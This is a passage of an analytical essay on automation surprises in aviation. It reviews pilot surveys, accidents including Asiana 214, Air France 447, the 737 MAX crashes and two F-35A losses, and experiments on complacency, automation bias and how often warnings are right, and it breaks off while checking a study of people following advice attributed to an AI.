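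However, the wording of the question almost guarantees a result like this. The researchers asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed "What is it doing now?", and people say this when they have just noticed something odd. In the NASA reports, controllers noticed the problem before the crew or at the same time in 20% of cases. For deviations from course, they noticed it first in 63%. These reports overrepresent the deviations that controllers see, but they show that surveys of pilots' own surprises can miss problems that someone else notices first. A complacent pilot can also discover a problem alone, by eventually checking the altimeter. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots might prefer to remember solving the problem themselves, but consider this explanation slightly far-fetched.

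### What pilots named as the cause

In their last test, De Boer and Dekker looked at what caused the events. They expected excess trust and poor situation awareness to be the most common causes if Parasuraman and Manzey were right, and lack of knowledge about the automation if Rankin and colleagues were right. Pilots could tick any number of nine printed causes or add their own, and they gave 315 reasons for the 180 events. They cited a system malfunction in 63% of events, a wrong manual input in 24% and a lack of knowledge in 19%, compared with 12% for excess trust or complacency and 8% for poor situation awareness.

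These percentages appear to have different denominators. The paper gives 38 mentions of excess trust, which is 12% of the 315 reasons but 21% of the 180 events. The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of events, since 63% of 315 would be 198, more than the number of events. The figures for wrong input and lack of knowledge are probably shares of events too. If they were shares of reasons, the five causes in the table below would account for 312 of the 315, leaving only three for all the other causes on the list. The table uses the same denominator for all five.

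| Cause named by pilots | Published figure | Number of mentions | Share of the 180 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | about 113 | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | about 43 | 24% |
| Too much trust, or complacency | 12% | 38 | **21%** |
| Lack of knowledge about the systems | 19% | about 34 | 19% |
| Poor situation awareness | 8% | 25 | **14%** |

After this correction, pilots blamed excess trust about as often as lack of knowledge, so the apparent advantage of the second explanation disappears. De Boer and Dekker also asked how often each cause contributes to automation surprises in general, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge scored 3.1, excess trust 2.9 and poor situation awareness 2.6, which still slightly favours the second explanation.

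The test now depends mostly on what pilots meant by "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker point out that the phrase could mean that the equipment was broken, that it worked as built but not as the designer intended, or that it worked as intended but the crew expected something else. They argue that certification makes the first two unlikely, so they count most of the 63% as lack of understanding. If they are right, the evidence strongly favors the second explanation.

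Their reading is plausible. At least 39 pilots must have blamed a malfunction and also reported no loss of trust, because the two groups add up to more than 180. It would be a little odd to trust a system just as much after it had broken, but pilots may also accept that equipment sometimes fails. The list of causes also included lack of knowledge, and pilots could tick both. Trippe and Mauro attributed 24% of the surprises in their sample to the automation or another technical system, although the reports rarely contained enough information to confirm a fault. If real faults are that common, we cannot assume that a pilot who reports one is mistaken. Maintenance records for the flights could have shown whether the faults were real, but the survey was anonymous.

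The Brazilian pilots ranked the causes differently. High workload and poor awareness of the modes came first with 41 mentions each, followed by fatigue with 31, lack of knowledge with 30 and system malfunction with 27. Malfunctions may rank lower here because the question was about mode confusion, which is by definition a pilot's misunderstanding. The ranking therefore depends partly on how researchers phrase the question. Pilots also can't easily tell whether they were complacent, because they would need to know how often they should have looked at something and didn't.

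De Boer and Dekker conclude that automation surprises reflect the complexity of the system and rarely individual under-performance. They consider terms such as "complacency" to be labels that blame the operator without explaining anything. They may be right, but their data give only slight support for choosing between complacency and complexity as explanations. Both could contribute, because a pilot can check the automation too seldom and also misunderstand what it will do. Experiments that record what people check while using an aid, described in a later section, can test more directly whether people check too seldom.

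### What pilots can explain

Researchers can also look for gaps in understanding by testing pilots' knowledge, rather than relying on their opinions about what went wrong. Mauro and colleagues, who wrote the altitude-capture question in the previous section, described five scenarios in which automation does something unexpected without malfunctioning, and asked airline pilots to explain them. They obtained 178 usable questionnaires. Each pilot received the scenario about a turn after take-off and two of the other four.

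The easiest scenario involved the localizer, a radio beam that marks the centreline of the runway. A controller gives the crew a sharp turn towards the beam, and the autopilot flies through it and comes back from the other side. A pilot flying by hand at the same speed and angle would have the same difficulty, so the answer requires little knowledge of the automation.

The two hardest scenarios involved the flight management computer. In the first, the pilot correctly enters a late change of runway, but the aircraft continues on its old heading. Approach procedures usually start from a particular runway and work backwards, so changing the runway can leave a gap in the programmed route, where the computer may hold the last heading. The problem does not occur if the crew makes the change before a waypoint that both approaches share, so the computer looks unpredictable. In the second, the pilot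 correctly programs a VNAV descent, but the aircraft misses its altitude restrictions. Whether it can meet them depends on its position, height, speed and energy, and the computer does not show its calculation.

| Scenario | All explanations good | Some good | None good | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies through the localizer | 83.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 89 |
| Altitude capture fails after a new clearance | 49.4% | 9.0% | 41.6% | 89 |
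| Aircraft does not turn after take-off | 48.3% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 178 |
| Aircraft does not join the approach to a new runway | 29.2% | 12.4% | 58.4% | 89 |
| VNAV descent misses its restrictions | 21.3% | 18.0% | 60.7% | 89 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of "19% to 86%" for good answers, but these appear to be numbers of pilots printed as percentages. Nineteen pilots gave only good explanations of the VNAV descent, and 86 did so for the turn after take-off.

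The scoring was fairly generous, because an accurate cause counted as a good explanation even if the pilot did not say how it led to the aircraft's behaviour. But the first column excludes pilots who gave one good explanation and one bad one. If they are included, 39% of pilots had at least one good explanation for the VNAV descent, still a minority. Some scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot flew, and the pilots answered on paper, without the displays that might have helped them in a cockpit.

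Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots understand automation less well as it becomes more complex. The pattern is clear, but it comes from only five scenarios, whose complexity the researchers ranked themselves. The hardest scenarios also hid the most information from the crew, so poor feedback may explain the results equally well.

Performance had no significant relationship with rank, years of flying, flight hours, recent flying or the source of the pilot's training on automation, even though experience varied widely, with captains averaging 10,854 hours and first officers 2,418. Pilots also seemed unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, as only eight said they knew little about aircraft automation. But those who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations, perhaps because understanding a system makes it seem more predictable.

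These results support one part of the second explanation, that many pilots do not fully understand how the automation works. They do not show how many real surprises this causes. They also provide no evidence about complacency, because a written test cannot measure how often a pilot checks an instrument in flight.

Experience does seem to affect how often pilots are surprised, since less experienced pilots reported more surprises in both the Dutch and the Brazilian surveys. This may be because pilots learn what the automation tends to do, even if they don't learn why. After several late runway changes, for example, a pilot may expect the aircraft to stay on its old heading and be ready to turn it by hand, but still be unable to explain what the computer did.

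## What happens when a surprise turns into an accident?

Most automation surprises end harmlessly because the crew notices the problem and has enough height and time to correct it. In six accidents between 2009 and 2025, four involving airliners and two involving F-35A fighters, the crews did not manage to correct the problem. The automation was conventional in all six.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that had stopped controlling speed

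On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board was approaching San Francisco in good weather. The pilot flying was a captain still in training on the 777, and the captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. They had no radio glideslope to follow, so they had to judge the descent largely by eye. A controller told them to maintain 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and by then they were well above the normal path.

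The pilot flying wanted to descend faster, so he selected the flight level change mode. He had apparently forgotten that less than a minute earlier he had set the target altitude to 3,000 feet, where they would climb if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so it started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed.

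The pilot flying thought the autothrottle would go back to controlling speed after he overrode it. He also thought it would always engage automatically to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The 777 has such a feature, but it does not work in HOLD mode. Two investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained this in a talk reported by AeroSafety World, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. A ground instructor at Asiana said he had warned the pilot's class about this exception.

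The mode display announced the change to HOLD for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the right speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing down with its engines at idle. It was also descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. At that rate, the crew had little time left:

500 feet ÷ 1,200 feet per minute = about 25 seconds

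The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed. The pilot flying took at least 24, partly because he had not trimmed the aircraft after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling on the control column with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so he was less likely to feel the few extra pounds needed as the speed fell. The crew tried to abandon the landing below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away. Its speed was 103 knots three seconds before impact, according to AIN (2014), an aviation news service. The aircraft hit the seawall, and three passengers died.

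The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) gives the probable cause as the crew's mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. It lists as contributing factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, and fatigue. Boeing had designed the aircraft's low-speed alert for cruising flight, and it came too late to help so close to the ground.

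### Air France 447: the autopilot hands over

Four years earlier, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain had left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a fallback set of rules with less protection against a stall.

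The pilot flying started a climb and stalled the aircraft without realising it. Ranaudo (2019) notes in *Startled* that the pilot had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. The French investigators, the BEA, attributed his excessive control movements to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected. They thought the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings.

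A screen displayed one failure message after another, but none of them identified the blocked probes or directed the crew to the right procedure. The BEA therefore recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study a dedicated warning for this situation.

The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) puts the first incorrect speeds at 2:10:05 and the impact with the sea at 2:14:28, so the crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft was already stalled. The BEA lists the inconsistent airspeeds as the first cause. The other causes concern the crew's control inputs, their failure to connect the lost airspeeds with the procedure, and their failure to recognise the stall.

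### The 737 MAX: a function the pilots had not heard of

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose higher when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail. MCAS was also meant to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training to switch to it. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

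MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It activated if a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

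On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted. His speed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser towards nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off until they retracted them. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

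The crew told controllers that they had a flight control problem, but spent much of the flight on the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer took a while to find it and was still reading it as the captain countered repeated nose-down movements. The captain then handed the first officer the controls. According to the timings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT), the automation trimmed nose down for about 24 seconds of the last minute and the first officer trimmed nose up for about ten. By the end, he was pulling with 93 pounds of force. The aircraft hit the sea a little over nine minutes after the first nose-down movement, killing all 189 people on board.

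Boeing's safety assessment had followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. KNKT's figures show why this mattered. The stabiliser moved 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second, and a single activation could move it by up to 2.5 degrees:

2.5 degrees ÷ 0.27 degrees per second = about 9 seconds

A pilot who used the trim switches after three seconds would therefore stop the stabiliser after about a third of its possible movement. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, but this did not stop the stabiliser. He used the trim switches after the full ten seconds the first time and after eight seconds the second time. KNKT considered the delay understandable, because he was reacting to the growing force on the column and had no indication that MCAS was causing it.

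Boeing had also tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) points out that the test pilots so did not have to deal with the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings at the same time. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but thought they would be no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilot would cancel each movement before the next.

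A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. After the stabiliser had moved automatically three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency for which pilots already memorised a procedure, and switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. After landing, he reported the speed and altitude warnings. His safety report also mentioned trim "running to the wrong direction", but he did not report the stick shaker or that he had switched off the motor, and the next crew took off without this information.

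After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered the addition of a description of repeated nose-down movements to the flight manual, with an instruction to switch off the trim motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar fault shortly after take-off. They discussed the switches and used them, but the nose was still trimmed too far down, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim movements towards nose up, so the motor was probably on again. MCAS activated five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

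### Two F-35s and the weight on their wheels

The F-35's flight computers use different control laws, or rules for moving the control surfaces, in the air and on the ground. They detect a landing from the weight on the wheels. This mattered in two accidents five years apart.

An F-35A instructor was returning to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on the night of 19 May 2020. He had set the automatic speed hold to 202 knots, about 50 knots too fast for landing, and he did not disengage it in time. There was no audible warning. The display in his helmet was misaligned and glowed green, so he had to squint through it to see the runway. The jet landed on all its wheels almost at once and bounced back into the air.

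The pilot selected full power and tried to raise the nose, but the tail surfaces moved to push it down. The F-35 pushes its nose down when it senses weight on its wheels, and neither the flight manual nor the training course explained this. The Air Force's investigators also found a previously unknown anomaly in the control logic. The conflicting commands had saturated the software, and three seconds of input from the pilot were not enough to overcome the saturation. Feeling "confused, helpless and ignored", he ejected. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all this happened within five seconds of the first touchdown. The investigators named the excessive speed and the conflicting tail movements as the two main causes. They also blamed the helmet display, fatigue linked to the jet's breathing system, and a simulator that did not behave like the real aircraft.

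On 28 January 2025, an F-35A's nose wheel did not retract properly after take-off from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, because water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid and frozen. The pilot ran through several checklists, held a conference call with engineers and tried to centre the wheel. Meanwhile, ice formed in the struts of the main landing gear and stopped them from extending fully. According to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*, all the valid sensors then indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. It switched to its on-ground control law while still flying and became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected with minor injuries.

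The pilot and engineers had been working on the nose wheel, and there is no indication in the wing's summary that any of them expected the control law to change. The summary also omits what the cockpit displays showed and how long the pilot had between the change and the ejection. The investigators attributed the accident to the contaminated fluid.

### How well does "automation surprise" fit?

All six accidents involved an automation surprise in the broad sense, because the automation did something the crew did not expect. They fit Woods and Sarter's three conditions less closely.

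| Accident | Did the automation act without an immediate instruction? | Was there a gap in the crew's mental model? | Was the feedback weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | Partly: the pilot triggered HOLD without meaning to | Yes | Yes: a small label that nobody noticed |
| Air France 447 | Yes | Partly: mostly about the failure and the stall | **No**: many warnings, but no diagnosis |
| Lion Air 610 | Yes | Yes | Partly: strong forces, but no sign of MCAS |
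| Ethiopian 302 | Yes | Partly: the manual now described the symptoms | Partly: as on Lion Air 610 |
| Eglin F-35A | Yes, after the bounce | Yes | Yes |
| Eielson F-35A | Yes | Probably | Unclear |

Asiana 214 fits best. The crew misunderstood a mode and discovered their mistake from the aircraft's speed, as crews usually do in simulator studies.

On Air France 447, the surprise was brief, and the crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected. They crashed because they then flew by hand for more than four minutes without recognising a stall. A clearer mode display would have done little to help, but a clear message about the airspeed might have.

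The 737 MAX accidents suggest that "weak feedback" is too simple a description. The crews could feel the column getting heavier and see the trim wheel turning as the stabiliser moved. But the stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments pointed to other problems, and the Lion Air crew chose a checklist that matched those warnings.

The term "automation surprise" describes only half of the Eglin accident. The speed hold worked as the pilot had set it, and he mistakenly left it on. The surprise came after the jet bounced, and knowing more about the control laws might not have helped him save it in five seconds. It would have been more useful for him to know beforehand how dangerous it was to land at that speed.

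The label fits the Eielson accident least well. The accident began with water in the hydraulic fluid, which better knowledge of the automation would not have removed. With that knowledge, the pilot and the engineers might have realized that continuing to work on the landing gear was risky, but having experts on the call did not prevent the loss. More sensors would not necessarily have helped either. A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS, but on the F-35, ice had affected both main struts, so all the sensors gave the same wrong reading.

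### How a minor problem goes sour

Woods and Sarter use the term "going sour" for accidents that start with a problem that looks minor and is, in principle, recoverable. While managing it, the people and the automation together turn it into a serious danger through a series of small mistakes and misunderstandings. The idea came from studies of incidents in operating theatres.

Part of the reason is that an unusual situation gives the crew more to monitor, discuss and decide. Automation that is awkward to use needs the most attention at these times, when the crew has little to spare. Because the Asiana crew descended late, for example, they still had flap changes and the landing checklist to do in the last few miles, when they also needed to watch the airspeed.

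Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it until the automation reaches its limits. The pilot then gets control late, with the aircraft already in difficulty. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control and give the example of uneven lift caused by ice. A good co-pilot would mention earlier that the aircraft was getting harder to fly. Air France 447 also had a bumpy transfer, but its autopilot disconnected suddenly and had not been compensating for a gradually worsening problem.

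Woods and Sarter think such accidents are rare because several things have to go wrong together and experienced people usually stop the sequence. The Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash illustrates both reasons. A third pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving while the captain was reaching for a checklist. The crew prevented an accident on that flight, but an incomplete report after landing allowed the sequence to continue.

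The going-sour pattern is useful, but it is easy to find after the fact. One of Woods and Sarter's tests is whether reviewers say all the necessary data was available and wonder why nobody put it together. People can say that about almost any accident once they know how it ended. If ice would have formed in the struts at Eielson whatever the pilot did, the people involved did not create the hazard by how they managed the situation, even though the sequence of a stuck wheel, a series of checklists and a lost aircraft looks like a case of going sour. Woods and Sarter also conceded that future data would be needed to determine whether such accidents were becoming a larger part of the risk.

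### Was it the pilots or the automation?

After most of these accidents, people argued about who was to blame. Boeing said the Asiana pilots' actions had stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed. The airline replied that the crew had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and the airline wanted an audible warning for when it stopped doing so. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash.

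Both sides had a point. The autothrottle worked as designed, and the crew could have saved the aircraft by looking at the airspeed. But the design made one mistake easy to make and hard to notice. Informa Markets reports that some experienced 777 pilots already called it the "FLCH trap", after the button for flight level change. The outcome also depended on a detail that had little to do with the pilots' competence. The cockpit has two switches for the flight directors, which display steering guidance, and the instructor turned them off at slightly different times. The NTSB found that if both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots.

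Investigators disagreed about the 737 MAX crashes. The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), and French and US investigators criticised it harshly. After Ethiopia left the NTSB's comments out of the report, the NTSB published them itself and complained that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). The NTSB had criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots in 2019, so it was not simply defending an American manufacturer. Indonesia's report listed nine contributing factors rather than a single culprit, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

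The Lion Air crew who landed safely showed that the emergency was survivable, and those who blame the pilots can cite them. But their landing did not show that an ordinary crew would respond correctly within seconds, as Boeing assumed. They needed three automatic movements to identify the problem, and they had an extra person in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches, used them and still crashed. A safety assessment has to cover crews like the Ethiopian one as well as the one that succeeded.

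An inaccurate simulator can also make it look as if the pilot should have coped. Two of the Eglin investigators landed safely in an F-35 simulator under the same conditions as the accident, but Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, confirmed that the simulator did not match the real jet's behaviour. The investigators concluded that the pilot had learned the wrong lesson from the simulator and might otherwise have recovered.

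Woods and Sarter reject the choice between "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations for accidents. A mode error, for example, requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently in different modes. They also object to replacing pilot error with designer error, because designers also work under pressures, such as cost and compatibility with older aircraft. By their account, analysts find a human contribution in about 70 to 75% of aviation mishaps. They see this figure as a reason to find out what led people to make the errors, while some others see it as a reason to remove humans or write stricter procedures for them.

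This is the most convincing account of how the accidents happened, but it does not settle who should change what. Attributing the accidents to several causes could also leave everyone with too little of the blame. When a mistake is predictable, reliability favours changing the design, because a manufacturer can change the logic once for a whole fleet, while training has to work for every pilot, including a tired one several years after the course. This argument does not excuse a crew that continues an unstable approach, which airline procedures already forbid.

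### What accidents cannot show

We cannot judge from accidents whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because nobody investigates a flight on which the autopilot held its altitude while the crew dealt with a sick passenger. If a system prevented ten accidents and caused one, only the one it caused would have a report. These six accidents are also a poor sample, because they are well known partly for the role automation played in them.

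In the Dutch survey, only about a tenth of the surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state. Woods and Sarter likewise found that breakdowns between crews and automation usually have no significant consequences in everyday flying. But the kind of misunderstanding that can be trivial at cruising altitude can also be fatal at 200 feet.

Accident rates for transport aircraft have continued to fall since highly automated models arrived in the 1980s, according to Ranaudo. Automation probably contributed, since it flies precisely, doesn't get tired and warns crews about terrain and other aircraft. But engines, weather forecasts and training have also improved over the same period, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the gain came from automation. A fair comparison would need accident rates for similar aircraft on similar routes, with and without a particular system.

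Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said when presenting the findings on Asiana 214 that the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand, but also that "automation has made aviation safer", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). The NTSB likewise recommended a simpler autothrottle and more flying by hand, but also a new automatic alert that would take height, speed and engine response into account during an approach.

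## When do pilots follow an aid too readily, and when do they ignore it?

The Asiana pilots relied on an autothrottle that had stopped controlling their speed. At Überlingen, one crew acted against a TCAS advisory that would probably have kept the two aircraft apart. These are opposite errors, so advice to trust automation less might have helped the Asiana crew but not the crew at Überlingen.

Lee and See, whose 2004 paper supplied the standard definition of trust in automation, argued that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the automation performs in the situation at hand. A 777 pilot can trust the autothrottle to maintain speed in most modes but not in HOLD, so a pilot who trusts it equally in every mode will be right on most flights and dangerously wrong on a few. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance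 in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, explain that operators who trust a system too much lose track of what it is doing, while those who trust it too little add to their workload by watching it constantly and needlessly.

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. They considered use hard to predict because trust, workload and risk all affect it, and people differ widely.

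### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency and automation bias are both forms of misuse. A pilot who stops checking the fuel gauges because the computer has always tracked the fuel correctly is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. A pilot who shuts down an engine after reading a fire message, without checking the engine's temperature, shows automation bias. Researchers had usually studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained them in terms of attention. In their review, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

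Misuse can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the aid gave no alert. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. More frequent checks would prevent many omissions but would not help an operator who looks at the gauges and still believes the aid.

### The engine that was not on fire

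*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested whether professional pilots would make either kind of error with conventional automation. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots already flew aircraft with electronic displays, and the simulator's displays resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. In some events, the automation failed without any alert to the pilot. In another, a false message indicated an engine fire. The pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire that they could have checked on their instruments.

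Afterwards, pilots said a message alone would not be enough to establish that an engine was on fire. Some also remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

Mosier and colleagues had also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. But pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling improves checking.

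The experiment has become a standard example of automation bias, but it involved only one false fire message, in a simulator where a needless shutdown endangered nobody. Airlines train pilots to respond promptly to fire warnings, and losing an engine is usually survivable, while an uncontrolled fire may not be. Shutting down the engine was therefore more reasonable than it looks, although it fell short of the standard the pilots set themselves. All the pilots had the aid, so the study can't show how well they would have done without it.

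### What an imperfect aid gains and costs

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared students working with and without an aid. Each of the 80 students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events needed attention. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and indicated which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

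Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. This is better evidence of complacency than the Dutch survey of airline pilots, because the unaided students' results show how many events people catch when they have to look for themselves. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

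Even so, the aided group did better overall. The table separates the averages by type of event. The unaided score in the third row is calculated from the other figures.

| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct instruction (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Aid stayed silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
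| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6 | −3.9 |
| **All 100 events** | **88.7** | **83.7** | **+5.0** |

The aid prevented about 11.2 errors and caused about 6.2. Whether it was worth having depends on how serious the two sets of errors are:

11.2 ÷ 6.2 = about 1.8

The students were better off without the aid if an error it caused did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an error it prevented. All errors counted equally in the experiment, but in a cockpit, shutting down a healthy engine is much worse than reporting a waypoint late.

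The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, even though they knew where to find the right answer, so overconfidence in the aid can't fully explain their errors. Checking a gauge took attention away from the tracking task, and since most instructions were right, a check usually confirmed what the student already expected.

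People may make more automation bias errors per failure when an aid is more reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But a more reliable aid also fails less often, so it can still be safer overall.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made as many errors as 48 students working alone. The students acting as co-pilots had to do multiplication problems as well as monitor, which left them little attention to spare for catching errors, but real co-pilots are often busy too. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission.

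### How often is a warning right?

Pilots also ignore aids, sometimes for good reasons. Suppose an aid catches 95% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. The share of its warnings that are correct depends on how common threats are, and can be well below 95%. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 cases.

| | Threat in 1 case in 100 | Threat in 1 case in 10 |
|---|---|---|
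| Real threats | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct warnings (95% of threats) | 95 | 950 |
| Safe cases | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| False alarms (5% of safe cases) | 495 | 450 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 95 ÷ 590 = **16%** | 950 ÷ 1,400 = **68%** |

When threats are rare, even a small rate of false alarms applies to so many safe cases that the false alarms outnumber the correct warnings. A pilot who hears six warnings from this aid can expect about five to be false. The same arithmetic applies to conventional aids and to those trained on data.

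A warning that is right 16% of the time still carries information. It raises the chance of a threat from 1% to 16%, while silence lowers it to about one in 1,900. Whether the pilot should act depends on what each mistake would cost. Acting makes sense if:

chance of a real threat × cost of ignoring it > chance of a false alarm × cost of acting needlessly

If 16% of warnings are real, obeying a warning and ignoring it do equal harm on average when ignoring a real threat is about five times as harmful as responding to a false alarm. A needless climb away from terrain uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while flying into a mountain kills everyone on board. A crew that cannot see the ground should therefore obey a terrain warning even if most such warnings are false.

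A pilot can reasonably choose not to act on the same kind of aid if a missed threat would do little harm, the response is itself risky, or there is time to check. For example, a pilot who gets a caution about low oil quantity can look at the oil pressure and temperature before deciding what to do, whereas a TCAS manoeuvre leaves no time for such checks.

Pilots can also go wrong by carrying a sensible habit into a different situation. A pilot who has learned on easy routes that most warnings are false may later fly routes where one case in ten is a real threat. The aid is the same, but two warnings in three are now right, so the level of trust that suited the old routes is too low.

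Designers can reduce false alarms by making the aid wait for stronger evidence, but it then misses more threats. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, distinguish this choice of threshold from the aid's sensitivity, which is how well it can tell threats from safe cases. Suppose a stricter threshold cut false alarms from 5% to 1% of safe cases but raised missed threats from 5% to 20%. If one case in 100 were a threat, 45% of the aid's warnings would then be right. Only a more sensitive aid can reduce both kinds of error. Showing the aid's confidence level for each warning might also help pilots decide, and a later section examines the evidence.

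### Following AI advice to identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) looked for both misuse and disuse of advice that people believed came from AI. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same test in 2022. The members of the public all had some university education and were no older than 25. No one in either group took part as a pilot.

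Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests. They prepared the advice themselves instead of using an actual AI, and assigned correct and incorrect recommendations at random.

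The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. The public changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages are out of all the trials, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

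They also report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, which they call algorithm aversion. By their account, this kind of disuse was deadly in 1988, when the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

However, the 45% probably doesn't measure rejection. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer to match it. The number of trials suggests that they included people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of trial involved AI advice:

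- public: 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 expected trials with AI advice, and the analysis has 1,592
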